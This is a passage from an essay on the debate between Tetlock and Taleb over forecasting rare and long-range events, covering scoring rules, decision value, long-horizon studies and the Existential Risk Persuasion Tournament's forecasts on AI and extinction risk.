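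Precaution can also be a reason for drastic action. In the first session of the *Edge Master Class 2015*, the advertising executive Rory Sutherland pointed out that a 5% chance that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction might have been enough to justify an invasion on precautionary grounds. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman added that any chance above zero would have been enough for Vice President Dick Cheney. An invasion can itself end in disaster, so "better safe than sorry" doesn't settle the matter until someone compares the chances of disaster from invading and from not invading.

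Taleb can reply that governments can choose which risks to act on without probabilities, by considering only risks that multiply. That rules out car accidents, but every new infectious disease can multiply. Most outbreaks end without a global disaster, and governments can't close their borders for all of them. Tetlock is right that they need probabilities to decide which outbreaks to act on. He has not shown that tournaments can supply good probabilities for the rarest threats, and he doesn't claim to have.

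### Scoring forecasts of rare events

Tetlock and colleagues say there are "sound statistical reasons" to expect the gains from their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. Neither they nor Taleb knows how rare an event must be before the gains disappear.

It is hard to tell from a forecaster's score whether they estimate the risk of rare events accurately. If 100 independent events each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance that none of them happens is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case, a forecaster who said 0.01% every time scores better than one who correctly said 1%, despite understating the risk a hundredfold. If each event has a 1-in-10,000 chance, there is a 99% chance that none of them happens, so a forecaster who calls them all impossible nearly always gets a perfect score. Real catastrophes may also share causes, which usually makes long quiet periods even more likely.

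For this sort of question, Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring, in which the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. If a 1% event occurs, a forecaster who said 1% gets a Brier score of 0.98 and one who said 0.01% gets almost exactly 1, so the Brier score barely separates them. Their logarithmic penalties are 4.6 and 9.2, and the penalty for someone who said 0% is infinite. Tetlock called this kind of result "reputational death" in 2015, and in 2018 he defended the milder Brier score, arguing that the harshest rules destroy almost everyone's reputation. A harsher rule makes sense when the purpose is to stop people from rounding small risks down to zero.

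But although the logarithmic rule makes each rare event more informative, it penalises an understated risk only when the event occurs. In the 37% of cases where nothing happens, the forecaster who said 0.01% still scores better, with a total penalty of 0.01 against 1.0.

Their other suggestion is to ask for full probability distributions, which would deal with Taleb's complaint that yes/no questions ignore the size of an event. Taleb and colleagues had already objected in 2020 that distributions built from exceedance probabilities miss extremes nobody has yet seen. Scores for these distributions would also take a very long time to show which forecaster is better. Two forecasters might agree on the chance that a disaster will kill more than 1,000 people, but one correctly puts the tail index at 1.05 and the other at 1.16, so their tail expectations differ threefold. The first does better on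 average under logarithmic scoring, but it would take about 1,700 disasters for that lead to reach twice its standard error.

Tetlock has two ideas for dealing with the shortage of events. The first is to check forecasts for coherence. Someone who gives the same probability of being paralysed in a car accident next week and next year has made a mistake, which researchers can detect without waiting for an accident. But coherent probabilities can still all be a hundred times too low, and the political scientist Robert Axelrod told Tetlock that slightly incoherent forecasters might be fairly good anyway. The second idea is to use simulated worlds, where researchers can know the true tail risks. In 2019 Tetlock publicly invited Taleb to test his approach in FOCUS, an IARPA project of this kind. Researchers can simulate as many catastrophes as they want, but skill at forecasting a simulation may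 not carry over to the real world.

### Is a better probability worth anything?

In 2023 Taleb and colleagues asked whether refining the estimated chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would make a difference "in any practical situation". Tetlock and colleagues had chosen an example more favourable to their case, in which a president raises the estimated chance of a pandemic from 1% to 10% after intelligence briefings in the autumn of 2019.

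Suppose a precaution costs 16 and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above 16%. At 15%, the expected loss is 15, so a sensible government would not buy it. At 17%, the government would buy it and come out ahead by 1 on average. Taleb's refinement from 15% to 17% therefore changes the decision but gains very little, and it would not change the decision if the precaution cost 10 or 20.

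The move from 1% to 10% justifies every precaution against the same loss that costs between 1 and 10, though this one is still too expensive. A precaution that costs 2, for example, now brings an average gain of 8. If the available precautions were spread evenly across all costs, the total gain would be about 20 times the gain from moving from 15% to 17%.

All of this depends on knowing the loss. If the disaster could cost 10,000 instead of 100, the precaution that costs 16 is worth buying at any probability above 0.16%, and the president should have bought it before the briefing. This is the situation Taleb has in mind. The size of the loss matters much more than the exact probability, so a cheap precaution needs hardly any forecasting to justify it. The briefing would still help the president decide on more expensive precautions, since those that cost between 100 and 1,000 are worth buying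 at a probability of 10% but not at 1%.

To be useful, a more accurate forecast also has to change what somebody does. Taleb and colleagues, several of whom work in insurance or finance, say that decision-makers are usually bad at using probabilities. In 2015 Kahneman, who had long supported Tetlock's work, wasn't sure there was much demand for slightly better accuracy, and he thought leaders would first have to decide at what probability they would act. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that a president would be more likely to listen to briefers with a proven record.

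The history of COVID-19 gives this only limited support. In Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox (Ep. 93)* (2020), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether the world would have been better off with a few more extreme forecasters who kept warning of pandemics. Tetlock replied that such warnings had been mainstream among epidemiologists for two decades, and that experts who exaggerated the yearly risk to 30% or 50% would have lost credibility when nothing happened. This is a good argument against exaggeration, but if the warnings were already mainstream, a lack of forecasts was not the main problem. A track record then helps only if it makes governments act on warnings they would otherwise ignore.

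### Track records and profits

Each side has also asked the other for financial evidence. Tetlock and colleagues challenged Taleb to publish the results of his strategies for protecting investors against crashes. Taleb and colleagues refused to treat this as a scientific test, and said that qualified investors could already see the returns of the fund in question. They asked in turn why superforecasters aren't rich if they are so good, and why they don't bet on sports and elections.

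The returns of Universa, the investment firm Taleb works with, would show whether its crash protection was cheap compared with the crashes that followed, but not whether yes/no forecasts are useful. A post that Tetlock shared in June 2020 put Universa's return at 12.8% for March 2020, against an average monthly loss of 0.22%. Taleb and colleagues say the journalist behind the criticism never asked for the audited returns. If these figures are right, one good month makes up for almost five years of losses. The returns would therefore be hard to interpret, for reasons Taleb himself has explained, because they depend mostly on whether the period happens to include a crash.

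Steady profits would be an impressive result for superforecasters, because they would have to beat market prices and not just other volunteers. When Cowen asked how Tetlock's best forecasters would compare with the staff of Goldman Sachs, Tetlock expected "a tight race". Even large profits wouldn't show skill at forecasting extremes. Taleb and colleagues note that the hedge funds with the best records were the most vulnerable in 2008. A lack of profits would also be weak evidence against the forecasters. An intelligence agency often needs answers to questions that no large market covers, and a forecaster can be useful for those without being able to beat the market.

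## Whether skill on short, resolvable questions carries over

Critics who accept yes/no questions can still doubt that people who do well in the tournaments can forecast the next decade or century. Most of the Good Judgment Project's forecasts were for one to six months ahead, and IARPA chose questions that observers could settle by a set date. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), a paper about relying on AI for difficult judgements, objects that real situations are much messier than these questions.

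Tetlock accepts much of this criticism. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) quotes his view that there is no evidence that anyone can forecast politics or economics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", apart from a few lucky hits. But this lack of evidence could mean either that long-range forecasts fail or that hardly anyone has tested them properly.

Muehlhauser's review suggests that hardly anyone has reliably measured the accuracy of long-range forecasts. He worked for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He examined earlier studies and commissioned a new one, but learned little from any of them. Many old forecasts were too vague to judge, and some of the precise ones were hard to check. For example, a 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the two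 sources researchers found disagreed, and one had figures only for people aged 15 and over. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and they often had little reason to expect anyone to check. Researchers usually had no simple rival method to compare the forecasts with, so a high success rate might only mean that the forecasts were easy.

### How accuracy changes with the horizon

Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the Good Judgment Project's unpublished fourth-year report to IARPA. It shows how well forecasters distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't, at different times before a question closed. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters were roughly at chance. Superforecasters were well above chance, and about as accurate as they were at 125 days.

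This is encouraging for superforecasters, but the longest question in the first season stayed open for 418 days. If later seasons were similar, few questions can have contributed to the far end of the chart. A year is also a short horizon for forecasting a risk such as a world war.

Tetlock's earlier project, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), asked experts for forecasts of up to 25 years, although few of those longer than five years had come due when the book appeared. Accuracy declined over longer horizons, but Muehlhauser found a smaller difference than he had expected between forecasts of one or two years and those of three to five. People nevertheless often cite the project as showing that expert accuracy declines towards chance within five years.

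Comparisons like these can mix the effect of a question's horizon with that of its difficulty. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the blogger niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from each of two public platforms, PredictionBook and Metaculus. Across all forecasts, the correlation between the Brier score and the time to resolution was only 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook. On PredictionBook, questions with longer horizons had slightly better scores. But when niplav compared forecasts on the same question, the later ones were generally more accurate.

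This is probably because people ask different kinds of questions about the distant future. A forecaster who gives tomorrow's coin toss a 50% chance of heads expects a Brier score of 0.25, while one who correctly gives a 2% chance that a stable country's borders will change within ten years expects about 0.02. The ten-year forecast scores far better even though it requires no more foresight.

Comparing forecasts on the same question removes this problem, but a forecaster's score can then improve just because less of the period remains. Suppose an earthquake has a 50% chance of striking a region within a year, with the same risk every day. If eleven months pass without one, the chance for the rest of the year is about 6%, so a forecast made then will usually score better than one made at the start.

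Estimates of how far ahead people can forecast are very unreliable. When niplav fitted curves to PredictionBook data to find the horizon at which forecasts become no better than guesses, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. Conclusions about accuracy can also depend on which questions are included. Metaculus responded to a claim that its yes/no forecasts about AI were "near chance" by saying that this conclusion required either a small subset of its questions or a doubtful reading of the Brier score.

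### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

A better design is to ask about the same countries at several horizons and compare the answers with a simple rule. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues did this in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, using forecasts left over from *Expert Political Judgment*. In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 people did the same for a similar list and also judged 40 possible border changes or secessions. Across the two years, 15 forecasters were specialists in proliferation and nine in borders. The others were highly educated generalists.

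The table gives average Brier scores on the simple scale. The "base rate" column shows the score for a rule that forecasts the same probability in every case, equal to how often changes turned out to happen. Nobody could have known that frequency in advance.

| Topic and horizon | Specialists | Generalists | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
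| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

On nuclear weapons, specialists' forecasts were more accurate than generalists' by 0.40 standard deviations. In their 25-year forecasts, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country did acquire nuclear weapons and 9% to the rest, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. On borders, generalists were ahead by 0.08 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

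Scores get worse with time partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five, so comparing forecasts with the base rate is more informative. On nuclear weapons, the specialists' error was about a third of the base-rate rule's at ten years and half at 25, so some skill lasted for decades. On borders, both groups had about two-thirds of the rule's error at five and ten years, but almost nine-tenths at 25, by which point their advantage had almost disappeared.

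Tetlock and his co-authors call their results the first systematic evidence of long-range geopolitical skill, but they also say they made the test easier by picking slow-moving variables to give forecasters "a sporting chance". The period was also fairly calm. Participants spent only about a minute on each country, and the scale had no options between 0% and 10% for small risks, so 65% of all answers were zero.

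The evidence is also weaker than the statistical test suggests. The test treats 126 combinations of country, year and horizon as separate cases, but only ten of them ended in a "yes". All ten came from India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a group that happened to worry about those three countries would have done very well.

None of the participants had qualified as superforecasters, because the tournaments began more than a decade later. The study is therefore evidence that some long-range forecasting is possible, but it does not show that people who win short contests can do it. If anything, it suggests that subject knowledge helps, because only the proliferation specialists stood out.

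The 1997 participants also estimated the chance of nuclear war, but even a 25-year record is weak evidence of who is right. Proliferation specialists put the risk over 25 years at 11% on average, against 18% for the others, and scored better because no war occurred. If war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average score across the 10- and 25-year forecasts would have been worse than the others', at 0.85 against 0.73. Over 100 years the two groups' estimates hardly differed, at 40% and 42%.

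### What resolvable questions leave out

To get a clear answer, a question writer may have to give up part of what people wanted to know. A 1964 forecast in Muehlhauser's collection predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. It sounds like an early vision of the internet, and Muehlhauser points out that it could count as true in different decades, depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. A tournament could have asked whether a million people would use such a system by 1991. But someone who foresaw the internet and expected it slightly later would have done badly, while someone who expected a large but unimportant government database might have done well.

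Open Philanthropy had the same trouble with its own grants. Muehlhauser says that most of its forecasts were imprecise because the things that mattered most to a decision were nearly impossible, or far too much work, to define exactly. This is a strong example for critics of resolvable questions, because the organisation wanted scoreable forecasts and had staff trained to make them.

Another solution is to name a judge. One question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest about threats to humanity, was whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for work on AI risk, would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. This avoids a long technical definition, but forecasters then have to predict Bostrom's judgment as well as the technology.

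Question selection excludes rare events as well as vague questions. IARPA's question writers aimed for events with probabilities between 10% and 90%, and even the 25-year study left out types of change that happened in less than 5% of cases over the whole period. The evidence is therefore weakest for events that are both distant and improbable. Human extinction is the extreme case, because nobody would survive to score a correct forecast.

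### Substitutes for waiting

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because important questions may take decades to resolve and those that resolve sooner may not matter much. They also argue that short-range skill can be enough if forecasters keep updating their forecasts and governments keep adjusting their policies. This is plausible for a danger that builds up slowly, but it fails if the warning comes too late to act on.

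One of their remedies builds on Tetlock's idea of using clusters of short-term questions as warning signs. For example, to forecast whether AI will seriously disrupt white-collar work by 2040, forecasters would look for several early signs, each of which should be closely related to that outcome but not to the other signs.

Suppose a scenario has a 10% chance, and a particular sign is twice as likely to appear if the scenario is coming than if it isn't. Seeing the sign raises the chance to 18%. Three such signs raise it to 47% if they are independent, but only to 18% if they all measure the same trend. Tournaments can score forecasts of whether the signs will appear. But the factor of two is an expert's hunch, and for a new kind of event nobody can check it in time.

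Conditional questions, of the form "if A happens, how likely is B?", can show why people disagree. Tetlock and his co-authors on the 25-year study imagine two forecasters in 1997. One thinks North Korea has a 20% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 90% chance of getting the bomb within ten years. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of then getting the bomb. Both put the chance that it survives and gets the bomb at 18%, so asking only about that combined outcome would not reveal their disagreement.

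Organisers can't score a forecast of B conditional on A if A never happens, and if B lies decades away, they still have to wait to score it. Conditional forecasts can also mislead governments about the effects of a policy. Forecasters may rightly expect more deaths if a government orders a lockdown than if it doesn't, simply because governments order lockdowns when outbreaks are bad.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to score forecasters without waiting for questions to resolve, by rewarding them for predicting what other forecasters will say. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into teams and ask each team to predict the other's median answer, which they can score the same day. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that this might work because, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy,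 the most accurate answer is the natural one for them all to choose. The organisers also have to prevent collusion and lazy guessing, which could produce agreement just as well.

In an experiment on questions with checkable outcomes, forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as forecasters scored on the outcomes, and both groups beat a control group. This shows that reciprocal scoring needn't make people less accurate. But forecasters can learn from experience which kinds of reasoning work on such questions, and they have much less chance to do so on questions about the next century.

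If two teams both put the risk of a catastrophe at 1% when it is really 5%, and each predicts the other perfectly, both get full marks. A team member who finds good evidence for 5% will still score better by saying 1%, unless the other team is likely to find the evidence too. Agreement between skilled groups who worked separately can rule out a careless mistake by one team, but it can't reveal an error they share. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock acknowledge that the method offers "only intersubjective truth", and want to credit it only where it reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict real outcomes.

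### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a group that includes Tetlock, ran the most direct test of whether short-run accuracy can settle a long-run dispute, in a tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, mostly specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biology or climate. They first forecast alone, then discussed their forecasts in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, and finally joined mixed teams and revised their answers. The organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

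Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI. The median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median specialist put it at 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for specialists. Neither group changed its forecasts much over four months of discussion.

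Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that supports their own view when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. As evidence, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The overestimate is a real mistake, but the difference between short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence of bias, because anyone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s has no reason to forecast anything extreme for 2024.

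The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates of very small probabilities can also depend heavily on the format of the question. In a related survey, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. Superforecasters are probably less affected by the format, but the survey did not test them.

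People already use the tournament's long-range forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs the benefits of research against the danger of engineered pandemics. It treats the forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating that danger, but acknowledges that they may be wrong.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute's post on these results, reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and specialists both did far better than educated members of the public, but the average individual in either group did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The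 institute attributes the rules' success partly to questions about unlikely events and slow-moving trends, so the selection of questions again affects what the scores mean.

On AI, the specialists did better. The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
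| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the superforecasters were further off every time. The four results are not independent, because the same general improvement in language models underlies them all. If they amount to a single surprise, they favour the specialists' view of AI progress by something like 2 to 1 or 4 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

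The specialists' lead may also come partly from a habit of expecting fast progress in their own fields. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also overestimated the capture of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. Even on AI, predicting the speed of progress correctly doesn't show that specialists are right about the risk that it will kill everyone. Faster progress should lead a superforecaster to raise a low estimate of that risk if it depended on slow progress, but not if it depended on people controlling advanced AI successfully.

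The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100, so the more accurate forecasters did not favour either side of the long-run disagreement. This is weak evidence that no link exists. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, says it takes around 100 questions to tell skill from luck, and the tournament has scored 38 so far. Nearly all the participants were also capable forecasters, so their accuracy varied less, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

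The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. It includes the one about Bostrom and artificial general intelligence, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and specialists 9%.
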